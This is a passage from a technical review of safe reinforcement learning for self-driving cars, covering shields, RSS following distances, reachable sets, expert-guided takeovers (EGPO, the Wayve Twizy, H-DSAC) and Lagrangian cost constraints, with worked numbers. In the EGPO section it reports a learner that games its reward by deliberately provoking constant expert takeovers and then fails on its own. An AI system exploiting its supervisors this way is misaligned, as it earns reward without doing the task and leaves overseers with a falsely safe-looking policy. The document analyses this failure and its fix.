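The evidence for test-time safety is thin, though. Five policies each driving 100 episodes of at most 30 seconds at 6 m/s cover no more than 90 km. By the formula from the previous section, 90 km without a collision shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about one per 30 km. The improvement on the baseline's one collision per 5 km is probably real, but the baseline's rate also varied widely between runs. In addition, each policy for the second task was the best of three versions saved late in training.

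The driving was also rough. When one unshielded policy approached a stationary vehicle, it switched between throttle and brake at every step and was still about 40 m away when the episode ended. Some shielded policies were jerky too, because the reward did not include comfort.

### Teaching the policy to manage without its shield

When a shield replaces an action, the learner sees only the result of the replacement. Suppose the learner proposes to accelerate and the shield makes the car brake. If the learner records the result under accelerating, it assigns the reward from braking to the wrong action. If it records the result under braking, it learns nothing about accelerating, and its estimate for that action stays more or less arbitrary. Either way, training does not teach it to stop proposing dangerous actions, and the car depends on the shield for as long as it drives.

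Zoon tested two remedies. One is to create an artificial experience for each blocked action, with a reward of −1 and a mark that the episode has ended. No later rewards count, as with a takeover in the Twizy experiment, so the estimated value of the blocked action moves towards −1. The learner treats the blocked action as a crash, although the car has carried on safely. It also stores the real result of the replacement action.

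The other remedy leaves the rewards alone and changes the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The usual loss is the mean squared error of the Q-values. The new version adds

λ Σᵢ Oᵢ · exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ),

where Qᵢ is the estimate for action i, Oᵢ is 1 if the shield would block that action and 0 otherwise, and λ and β are constants that the developer chooses. The fraction is large when a blocked action has a high estimate compared with the others. For example, with β = 1, a blocked action with an estimate of 2 and two permitted actions with estimates of 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67. If training lowers the blocked action's estimate to 0, it falls to 0.21.

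The table shows how the final policies drove in the second task, with averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Training method | Shield on in the test? | Collisions per km | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN without a shield | No | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.5 |
| Safety Checking Shield, fabricated experiences | No | 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
| Safety Checking Shield, changed loss | No | 0.0 | 7.0 ± 0.2 |
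| Safety Checking Shield, neither remedy | No | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 |
| Safety Checking Shield, neither remedy | Yes | 0.0 | 6.5 ± 0.7 |

The changed loss produced the fastest policies, but the average excludes one run that Zoon replaced after it failed with a numerical error.

The last two rows show the same policies tested with and without the shield. They look as good as the others when the shield is on, but without it they crash more often on average than policies that never had a shield. By the end of training, the shield was replacing about one in three of their actions. A shielded car's collision count is therefore weak evidence of what its policy has learned, unless the developers also report how often the shield intervened.

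Results on other tasks give some support for penalising blocked actions. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, and found that a penalty for each intervention improved training. They also point out that the best way to record an intervention depends on the algorithm. A DDQN can use the replacement action directly because it can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose, whereas PPO is designed for data from its current policy, which replacement actions are not.

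### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

The Safety Checking Shield treats the vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle. This matters little at 6 m/s, but at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that can brake at 8 m/s² would need a gap of 65 m to keep its speed. A more realistic rule accounts for the distance the vehicle ahead also needs to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a rule at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. It covers cutting in, right of way and limited visibility as well as following distance. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

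d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b_r is the least it will brake afterwards, and b_f is the most the front car is assumed to brake.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its response time of ρ = 0.5 s, then brakes at b_r = 4 m/s². The front car brakes at b_f = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the minimum gap to 22.0 m.

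One number chosen by an expert therefore nearly halves the gap. With cars 5 m long, a full lane of traffic would carry about 1,590 cars an hour at the longer gap and 2,670 at the shorter one. But if developers set b_r to 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the shorter gap is too small. In the worst case the formula covers, the rear car hits the front car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

The assumption about the front car has a similar effect. If b_f is infinite, the last term disappears and the 40.4 m gap grows to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme because it would prevent normal traffic flow. A lower b_f permits shorter gaps, but their proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They therefore want regulators to set these values and to vary them for wet or icy roads. A learner behind an RSS shield can learn to drive within the limits but not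 whether they are too strict or too loose.

The proof starts from the moment the gap first becomes unsafe. The rear car may then accelerate by at most a for up to ρ seconds, after which it must brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees enough room for this response, so each dangerous period ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the lowest, which keeps the check fast enough to run while driving.

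*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the following-distance part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. It also translated the proven model into Python code while preserving the safety proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way to break safety down into conditions that a program can check, more than a method of driving. That makes RSS a natural basis for a shield, since the policy inside can be anything, including a neural network with random weights.

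### Reachable sets and other people's mistakes

A distance formula covers only the kind of situation it was derived for. A reachability-based check is more general because it calculates every position other road users could reach and tests whether the car's planned movement stays clear of those positions.

If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it will be between 16 and 21 m further on after one second, and between 24 and 44 m after two. The range of possible positions grows from 5 m to 20 m in that extra second, so such checks look only a short time ahead. They also require the planned movement to end in a state from which the autonomous car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

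Matthias Althoff's group in Munich, to which Krasowski and colleagues belong, has developed many of these methods. In their general description, the calculated set must contain everything that can happen. It may be larger than necessary, but the shield then blocks some harmless actions. If the set meets this requirement and the car starts in a state that has passed the check, the car always has another safe action to take.

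The shield can enforce the result in three ways. For example, the policy might propose an acceleration of 2 m/s² when only −1 m/s² or less is safe. Action replacement substitutes another safe action, such as full braking or an action chosen by a human. Action projection picks the closest safe value, −1 m/s². Action masking lets the policy choose only from the safe values. All three kept the pendulum and the quadrotor safe in the group's experiments, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. The ranking may differ for driving, where full braking can disturb the traffic behind.

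Zoon summarises an earlier driving study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff that used masking for lane changes in simulation. The policy could choose only from actions that were safe given the predicted movements of other vehicles. If no action was safe, a fail-safe controller took over.

Deciding what other road users might do is hard. An oncoming car can swerve across the centre line at any moment, but if the set of possible positions included that, the shield would block driving on any two-way road. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) reports that Althoff and colleagues leave out behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. The shield then guarantees that the car will not cause a collision within the next second or two.

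This is much weaker than a guarantee of no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides. It cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and could avoid that risk only by staying in the car park. Krasowski and colleagues call the weaker standard legal or passive safety. A car that meets it can still collide frequently if other drivers often break the rules that the model assumes. The expert knowledge needed here includes judging which mistakes by other drivers the car should be ready for.

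The guarantee also depends on what the car perceives, so even a flawless check cannot guard against hitting a pedestrian whom the cameras have missed. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the shield receives the full state to within a known margin of error, and the Delft thesis assumes perfect information from the simulator.

### Learning the check from data

Hand-written limits have to cover the worst case, so they are often too cautious for ordinary driving. Data can make them fit real driving more closely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used predictions of other drivers' behaviour to restrict exploration at intersections, because idealised models did not handle the randomness of real traffic well. Zoon also describes a racing system by Niu and colleagues that trained with a rule-based safety check at low speed, then switched to one built from data at high speed.

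SOOPER, the 2026 algorithm from the previous section, also relies on a learned model, and its guarantee limits only the average cost. Guarantees typically weaken in this way when a model is learned from data. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish hard guarantees, which exclude every unsafe action as long as the model's assumptions hold, from probabilistic ones, under which some unsafe actions go undetected.

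A hard guarantee about braking needs an argument from outside the test data that a car's braking cannot fall below the assumed limit. Suppose engineers measure a car's braking 999 times across a range of conditions and use the weakest result as the limit. The next stop under the same range of conditions is as likely as any of the others to be the weakest of the thousand, so there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it falls below the limit. More tests reduce this chance but never bring it to zero.

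Other drivers pose a further problem because their behaviour depends on what the car does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict the accident rate of one policy almost perfectly, yet fail for a new policy that occasionally does something odd and confuses human drivers. A shield that learned from data collected under an earlier policy can fail in the same way.

An imperfect shield also makes it more important that the policy learns to avoid danger by itself. Suppose a car makes a decision every 1.5 seconds, or 2,400 an hour, and its shield misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If a third of the proposed actions are dangerous, as with the policies in the Delft thesis that had neither remedy, the shield has to catch 800 an hour and misses one about every 75 minutes. If only 1% are dangerous, it misses one about every 42 hours. Not every miss leads to a crash,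 but even the lower rate is far too high for a road.

### Where the shielded car still relies on experts

The Delft thesis used expert knowledge at five of the seven entry points. The simulator gave the cars exact speeds and gaps, and their actions came with a table of measured accelerations. The reward function penalized collisions and rewarded speed. The run-time checks contained most of the driving knowledge, including the braking formula, the 10 m buffer and the IDM. The training world was a single straight road, and in the second task each episode began with enough room to stop. The starting policy and demonstrations added no expert knowledge, because the network began with random weights and was trained without recordings of human drivers.

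## Experts who take over: guardian policies and safety drivers

A shield protects a car only from dangers that somebody has expressed as a formula. A driving instructor can work without one, by watching the learner, taking the controls when the learner is about to make a mistake, and showing how to get out of trouble. Researchers have copied this arrangement, using trained policies, people at a simulator's steering wheel, or safety drivers in real cars as the instructor. All of these methods assume that a competent driver already exists.

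The instructor also has to act in time. In many methods, people only rate recorded drives or suggest good actions, and *HAIM-DRL* (2024) warns that the learner then explores without sufficient safeguards.

### Taking over when the expert disagrees

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the instructor with a program. Its method, EGPO, adds a guardian made up of an expert policy and a switch. The expert policy gives the probability E(a|s) that the expert would choose action a in state s. The switch lets the learner's action through if this probability is at least η, a threshold that the developers set. Otherwise the car carries out an action drawn from the expert policy.

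Suppose the vehicle ahead is slowing down, and the expert assigns a probability of 60% to gentle braking, 30% to coasting, 8% to hard braking and 2% to accelerating. With η = 0.05, the learner may choose any of the first three. If it tries to accelerate, the expert takes over and most likely brakes gently.

This switch measures disagreement with the expert rather than danger, so it needs no braking formula or prediction of other cars, but it also blocks safe actions that the expert would rarely choose. At η = 0 the expert never takes over, and at η = 1 it does all the driving. Performance fell as η rose above 0.05, because the learner had less freedom to explore.

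Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on the danger during training. Suppose that in every state the expert's probability of an unsafe action is at most ε. If the expert gave a single unsafe action a probability of η or more, its own error rate would be at least η. So when ε is smaller than η, the switch cannot let an immediately unsafe action through. The remaining danger comes from the expert's own errors and from accepted actions that lead to trouble later. The limit on V, the discounted number of failures, is

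V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where K is the largest number of actions that the switch accepts in any state. The first factor is the limit for the expert driving alone. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 3, the bracket comes to 318. An expert that fails once in a million steps therefore has a limit of 0.0001 when driving alone, and the guarded learner has a limit of about 0.03.

This guarantee is loose and holds only if the car chooses from a discrete set of actions. In the experiments, steering and acceleration are continuous, so E(a|s) is a probability density and K is an area. A learner can then concentrate its probability on a narrow band of unsafe actions that the expert accepts but almost never chooses. The published proof fails in this case because it treats the learner's density as if it could never exceed 1.

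### Learning from takeovers without provoking them

Each takeover produces a partial demonstration, a short stretch of expert driving that begins where the learner went wrong. Ordinary driving recordings contain few recoveries from such mistakes.

The learner uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a critic beside the policy, as in the Twizy experiment, and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. The partial demonstrations cause a difficulty for the critic. They record what happened after the expert's actions but not what would have happened after the learner's, so the critic may overestimate the latter. EGPO therefore adds a term to the critic's loss, taken from a method called conservative Q-learning (CQL):

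β × (average Q of the learner's actions − average Q of the expert's actions).

Both averages cover only states in which the expert was driving. If the critic estimates a value of 5 for accelerating and 3 for the expert's braking, the difference is 2, and training reduces it by lowering the first estimate and raising the second. The term resembles the penalties for blocked actions in Zoon's thesis. Without it, the final success rate fell from 85% to 80%, a drop no larger than the spread between training runs, and training became less stable.

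Takeovers also create a loophole, because the learner collects the reward for progress the car makes while the expert drives. A learner can therefore score well by driving so badly that the expert never hands back control. In an experiment without the safeguard against this, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road, which triggered constant takeovers. When tested without the guardian, it left the road every time.

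The safeguard is a constraint that limits the expert to controlling the car for an average of at most C = 20 steps per episode, out of a possible 1,500. The learner maximises expected reward within this limit, and training subtracts a penalty λ for each step above it. A PID controller, a feedback rule common in cruise control, sets λ from the current excess, the accumulated past excess and how fast the excess is changing. If the expert drives for 50 steps per episode, the excess is 30, and the current excess alone adds 5 × 30 = 150 to λ. With a simpler way of adjusting λ, the success rate was only 67%.

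### Results in MetaDrive

The team tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts automatically. The learner trained on 100 scenes with dense traffic, traffic cones and broken-down vehicles, and was tested on 50 others. It observed its own speed and heading, directions to the destination, and 240 distances measured by simulated lasers with a range of 50 m. Its reward consisted of forward progress and a bonus of 20 for arriving. Each collision added 1 to a separate cost.

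Training lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The cost per episode stayed close to zero throughout and was lower than when the expert drove alone. The table shows the final policies' driving results without a guardian, averaged over five training runs. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning.

| Method | Expert help in training | Success rate | Cost per episode |
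|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Takeovers | 85% | 0.56 |
| The expert itself | – | 86% | 1.26 |
| SAC with a penalty for collisions | None | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC with a cost limit | None | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO with a cost limit | None | 43% | 1.03 |
| CQL | 250,000 recorded steps | 72% | 0.24 |
| Behaviour cloning | 250,000 recorded steps | 57% | 0.13 |

Behaviour cloning had the lowest safety cost, but its car averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO, and often failed to reach its destination. It therefore had fewer chances to collide.

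The learner still reached 79% success when the reward was set to zero and it could learn only from the expert's takeovers. In another variation, the team replaced the switch with rules that triggered a takeover close to another vehicle or the road's edge, and success fell to 57%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing rules for every danger, but they tried only simple distance rules, which are much cruder than the braking calculations in the previous section.

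### What the expert cost

The team also trained the expert by reinforcement learning, in the same simulator. They used PPO with a cost limit, doubled the cost of collisions and added further penalties for dangerous actions. The expert learned from batches of 160,000 steps, each four-fifths as large as EGPO's entire training data. The comparison of sample efficiency leaves out this earlier training, and the near-zero training cost leaves out the expert's crashes.

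The trained expert served mainly as a stand-in for a human, and a mediocre one, with more than one collision per episode. The policy trained under it succeeded about as often (85% of the time, compared with the expert's 86%) and had less than half the safety cost. When the team used weaker experts, with success rates of 60% and 30%, training became more dangerous and the final policies earned less reward.

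In a small trial, a person took the expert's place and supervised the learner with a steering wheel and pedals. After 15,000 steps on one map, or about 50 minutes of driving, the policy succeeded in 90% of tests, with a total safety cost of about 6 during training. SAC with a cost limit reached 94%, but it took 185,000 steps and incurred a total cost of 452. Much of the difference in cost is due to the longer training. Per 1,000 steps, the cost was 0.4 with human supervision and 2.4 for SAC, so if the speeds were similar, human supervision reduced the cost per kilometre roughly sixfold.

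A successor to EGPO in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) relies on human experts and also limits takeovers. It was safer during training than reinforcement learning and imitation baselines, but its policies drove slowly and yielded too often at intersections. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the learner saw a lot of braking.

### The Renault Twizy in 2018

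People had guarded reinforcement learners on real roads before EGPO. In 2007, Riedmiller and colleagues taught a car to follow a GPS path in an area without obstacles. Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, a British company, built on that work and describe their 2018 Twizy experiment as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous car.

The Twizy's reward amounted to the distance it drove before the safety driver intervened. The car learned that an episode had ended badly, but the driver's steering correction was not part of the training data, so the driver did not provide demonstrations as the expert in EGPO does.

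After each episode, the driver took about 10 seconds to return the car to the middle of the lane, while an on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks. The more successful version first compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compact code. The autoencoder learned from five episodes of random driving. This version's 11 training episodes covered 195.5 m and took 15 minutes, compared with 37 minutes of training for the version without compression. An episode can contain at most one takeover, so the driver intervened no more than 11 times. The car then drove the test road without help.

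For comparison, a car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 takeovers on the test road, and one that acted at random needed 34. The task therefore required steering, but it was still narrow, because the car did not have to choose a route or deal with traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team cancelled the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state.

The speed limit was 10 km/h, which made the safety driver's job much easier. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 3.4 m to stop from that speed, but 53 m from 72 km/h. A safety driver who can prevent crashes at low speed on an empty road may therefore be unable to do so at high speed in traffic.

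The test result is also weak evidence of reliability because it is each version's best performance. By the formula Kalra and Paddock use, one 250 m run without a takeover shows with 95% confidence only that takeovers happen less than once every 83 m on average.

The team had already done much of the trial and error in a simulator they built, which randomly generated country roads. They used it to choose the learning rate, the amount of exploration noise and the rule for ending an episode. They found that ending episodes early, before the car had strayed far, produced better policies. This suggests that a safety driver who intervenes early may improve learning as well as safety.

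Kendall and colleagues foresaw that the training signal from takeovers would weaken as the car improved and takeovers became rarer. They also noted that the reward could lead a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in the UK.

### Letting rules drive the car back

Someone had to put the Twizy back in its lane after every episode. This takes a few seconds on a short, straight road, but much longer at a busy roundabout, where a person would have to drive the car back round to the entrance each time. In *Autonomous Algorithm for Training Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Human Intervention*, Lee, Kwon and Seo (2024) used a rule-based planner to return the car instead. Such planners may be stiff and overcautious, but that does not matter much on the return trip.

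The algorithm must first decide when to stop an episode. It treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous and measures familiarity with two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns a top-down picture of the scene into a list of numbers. The other is trained to predict those numbers. Its error is small for scenes that were common in its training and large for new ones, and the episode ends when the error exceeds 1.4. The rule-based planner then drives the car on to the goal and back to a starting point.

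During this drive, the algorithm records how unfamiliar the rest of the route is. It uses the average for each starting point to choose the next start, skipping points with an average below 1.0 or above 1.7. Starts below this range teach the learner little, and starts above it put the learner in situations it cannot handle yet. Early in training, episodes ended near their starting points. Later, the car got almost to the goal before the planner took over.

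Lee and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on five tasks, in which the other vehicles ignored traffic lights. The learner chose only between high-level actions such as go, crawl and stop. The table gives the number of manual resets during training.

| Task | Reset after every episode | Rule-based return only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 600 | 109 | 70 |
| Three-way intersection | 600 | 129 | 85 |
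| Four-way intersection | 600 | 144 | 104 |
| Five-way intersection | 600 | 75 | 54 |
| Roundabout | 500 | 73 | 47 |

The full method's success rates were between 85% and 100%, within one percentage point of those achieved with a reset after every episode. Most of the reduction in resets came from the rule-based return, and choosing when to stop and where to start reduced the remaining resets by about a third.

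Despite these figures, the method is not yet suitable for a real car. The car needed a manual reset when it collided, failed to reach the goal or could not get back, so some of the 47 resets at the roundabout may have followed crashes. Familiarity is also an imperfect measure of danger. A learner may have seen a fast oncoming car many times and still misjudge the gap. A harmless new scene also ends the episode early, which can delay exploration, a drawback acknowledged in the paper.

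### A campus road in 2025

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that learned to drive on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Like the Twizy's policy, it started from random weights, with a human ready to take over at any time. The method, H-DSAC, uses no reward.

When the human takes over, the algorithm stores both the human's action and the action the policy had proposed. It trains the critic to assign a value of 1 to the human's action and −1 to the policy's. For stretches without a takeover, it passes these values backwards with the same kind of equation as in the Twizy experiment, but with the reward r set to zero. For example, if γ = 0.9 and we leave out a bonus for varied actions, an action that leads to a state worth −1 receives −0.9, and the action before it receives −0.81. The policy learns to avoid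 situations that tend to end in a takeover. The critic also estimates how uncertain each value is.

The researchers first compared methods in MetaDrive. A human supplied 14,800 of the 50,000 training steps, and the total cost of collisions was 32, or 0.64 per 1,000 steps. Without a human, the underlying algorithm trained for a million steps and had a total cost of about 7,400, or 7.4 per 1,000 steps. The human driving alone had a cost of 0.46 per 1,000 steps, which shows how closely the guardian's skill limits the safety of training. Final success rates were 83% with human help and 77% without, against 97% for the human alone. Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier reward-free method, reached 80% with slightly more human data, so H-DSAC's improvement over it is small.

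On campus, the car trained for 100,000 steps at ten steps per second. The paper reports that this took about two hours, although 100,000 steps at that rate take nearly 2.8 hours. The car behaved almost at random for the first 10,000 steps, and the human took over often. Takeovers became rarer until about step 50,000, when the team introduced more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The takeover rate jumped, then fell again by step 60,000. By step 80,000, the car could complete the training route without help. In tests, it also drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection.

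This is a much broader task than staying in a lane at 10 km/h, but the policy also received far more help with perception. Other software supplied the car's distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane, the distances to detected obstacles, the next 30 checkpoints, and instructions such as "turn left". The paper plots the takeover rate but does not give the number of takeovers, so readers cannot calculate how much human work the car needed or compare it directly with the Twizy's 11 episodes.

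### Whether the human was right

H-DSAC gives every human correction the highest value and every overruled action the lowest, which makes sense only if the human usually chooses better than the learner. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this assumption with eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, who supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People have more practice at driving than at controlling robots, but they may still take over when the learner was about to recover by itself.

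Drivers may also take over because of personal preference. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five licensed drivers watched the learner's predicted path on a screen and were instructed to intervene if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted to do. Showing the path in advance gives people time to act before the car is in danger. But a learner that sees only the takeover cannot tell whether the driver was avoiding a collision or preferred the other lane.

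Constant supervision is also tiring. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how, in many current systems, the operator has to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its system assigns these decisions to a second learned policy and keeps a human as a backup. This saves work, but the second policy also has to learn to recognize dangerous situations.

### Advice that fades

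*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner request help from an expert instead of having the expert watch constantly. The learner had to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. It used a camera and a laser scanner and controlled only the acceleration, while a separate controller steered. The expert was CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based program with access to the exact state of every vehicle.

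The learner requests advice when either of two measures of uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of that measure's recent values. The first measure compares several value estimators, each trained on a different part of the learner's experience. If their estimates differ, the situation is unfamiliar. The second measure uses the range of outcomes that each estimator predicts for an action. If the bad outcomes vary widely, the action is risky even in a familiar place, for example at an intersection with a blocked view.

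It then follows the expert for several steps before it must drive without advice for a while. In fairly dense traffic, 67% of crossings succeeded without any advice, and single steps of advice did not improve on that. Alternating five steps with the expert and five without raised the rate to 74%. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that one step of a manoeuvre does not show the learner how to complete it. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) reports a similar effect in an imitation system with human takeovers. Performance fell sharply when the researchers limited human intervention to 1,500 frames, while interventions in the data averaged between 2,000 and 3,000 frames.

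More advice was not always better. The table shows success rates for different advice budgets, given as a share of the training steps, with five-step periods.

| Advice budget | Fairly dense traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 55% |
| 25% | 69% | 58% |
| 50% | 74% | 61% |
| 75% | 64% | 47% |

With the largest budget, the learner did worse than with no expert, which the paper attributes to over-reliance on the expert. Each figure comes from only three training runs, with standard deviations of about three to nine percentage points, so the gains at 25% could be chance. The drop from 61% to 47% in the densest traffic is less likely to be chance.

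The design should make advice rarer as the learner becomes more confident, but the percentile rule weakens this effect. If the threshold is the 90th percentile of recent uncertainty values, about one step in ten exceeds it whenever uncertainty is steady, even at a low level. Requests become rarer while uncertainty is falling, and they stop when the budget runs out.

Another difference from H-DSAC is that Abouelazm and colleagues score the expert's actions with the same reward as the learner's own. The learner can therefore find out that the expert was wrong and do better, but somebody has to design the reward.

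Asking for help is less safe than having a guardian, because a learner that is confident but mistaken does not ask. The reported results do not show how much this matters, because they cover driving after training and not collisions during it. The team also tried using uncertainty as a run-time check, making the finished policy brake to a stop whenever the risk measure was unusually high. This raised the success rate in fairly dense traffic to 76%, so about one crossing in four still failed.

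### Where guarded learners still rely on experts

EGPO uses expert knowledge at every entry point except the starting policy. The simulator supplied exact distances, the vehicle's physics and the traffic, and people wrote the reward for progress. The guardian checked the learner's actions at run time, and its takeovers served as demonstrations. The learner's reward contained no collision penalties, but the guardian had been trained with them, so they still influenced the learner indirectly.

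The Twizy relied on expert knowledge for four things: a hand-built speed controller, a simple reward, the safety driver, and a training world of one quiet road with a reset to the lane centre. It used no demonstrations, and its camera image had no lane or obstacle labels. The car in Tianjin needed no reward, but it relied on processed perception, human demonstrations, a human guardian, and a route on which people decided when the harder traffic would begin.

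## Learning from a crash cost: constrained reinforcement learning

Shields and guardians depend on someone who already knows how to avoid a crash. Constrained reinforcement learning needs less expert knowledge. Developers define what counts as harm and how much of it they will accept, and the learner learns to stay below that limit, but it learns about crashes mostly from those it has during training.

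### Putting a price on crashes

Formally, the learner has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

This is the constrained Markov decision process from the first section, where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit on that cost. As in the example there, a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so J_C is the crash rate.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. The learner maximises

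J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels out. After each batch of driving, the algorithm adjusts this price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is d = 0.01, the policy crashes in 5% of episodes, and η = 10. Then λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4, and the next policy update penalizes crashes more heavily. If the policy then stops crashing altogether, λ falls by 0.1 per update. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the car for crashing.

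A fixed crash penalty in the reward works like a constant λ whose value developers have to guess. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. One earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the other earns 70 at a cost of 5. Only the second meets the limit, but the first scores higher after the penalty until λ exceeds 20/7 (about 2.9). Developers don't know this threshold before training, so the algorithm searches for it.

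PPO with such a multiplier is called PPO-Lagrangian. It trains a second critic to estimate future cost, so a crash also raises the estimated cost of the states that led to it. With γ = 0.99, a state from which a crash is certain in 30 steps has an expected cost of 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. The agent can therefore learn that tailgating is dangerous without being given a formula for the safe gap.

### Ten thousand permitted crashes

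A limit of 0.01 crashes per episode allows 10,000 crashes in a million episodes, and modern training runs can be much longer. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) trained vehicle controllers for 100,000 iterations of 256 simulated drives each, or 25.6 million drives in all. The same limit would allow 256,000 crashes over that many drives.

The limit also applies only to the average. If one trip in twenty includes a roundabout and the car crashes at every fifth roundabout but nowhere else, its overall crash rate is exactly 0.01.

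Even this average is not guaranteed during training, because λ rises only after the crashes have happened. A policy that crashes in half of its first 20,000 episodes has used up the 10,000 crashes. Later in training, the delay can make the policy's cost oscillate around the limit. With the textbook's two policies and η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.4 per update while the learner drives the costly one. Once λ passes 2.9, the learner changes to the safe one, and λ falls by 0.3 per update until the learner switches back. The cost averages 8 over time, but the learner breaks the limit in three of every seven updates.

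Real policies change more gradually, but they show the same pattern. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) explains that the standard update adds up past violations, which tends to produce oscillations. It proposes instead the kind of PID controller that EGPO used to limit takeovers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillations with a more elaborate controller, so far only in simulation. In *Epigraph Form*, the unsafe fraction oscillated during training for both PPO-Lagrangian and a constrained version of the Twizy's algorithm, though the comparison rests on a single random seed. In two of the paper's three training scenarios, raising PPO-Lagrangian's initial λ from 4 to 6 made the car follow its path less accurately without making it much safer.

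A policy may also still exceed its cost limit when training ends. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated racing cars with a limit of 25 per episode. After a million steps, PPO-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 55.8, compared with 269 for PPO without a limit. A version with a PID controller reached 22.8 but earned almost no reward. Their follow-up, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), reports that none of a range of policies tested on this track completed even the first of seven stages; a low cost mostly meant that the car had barely moved.

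### Long-term and short-term constraints

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a limit on average cost does not keep a car safe from moment to moment. They keep that limit as a long-term constraint and add a short-term one (*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*).

The long-term constraint keeps the expected discounted cost of a drive below a threshold, where each collision or lane departure adds a cost of 1. The short-term constraint requires every state in a five-step sequence to be "feasible", meaning that it carries no risk of a collision. A validation network B, trained on the car's own driving, classifies each sequence. Its output should be zero or less if every state is feasible, and positive otherwise.

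Each constraint has its own multiplier. When PPO updates the policy, it weighs each action by

A − λ_l A_c − λ_s B,

where A is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average action, A_c is how much more cost it brings, and λ_l and λ_s are the long-term and short-term multipliers. Training starts with λ_l = 0.1 and λ_s = 0.5. Suppose the car accelerates into a narrow gap, with A = 1, A_c = 2 and B = 3. The sum is 1 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the action becomes less likely. Without the short-term term, the sum would be 0.8 and the action would become more likely.

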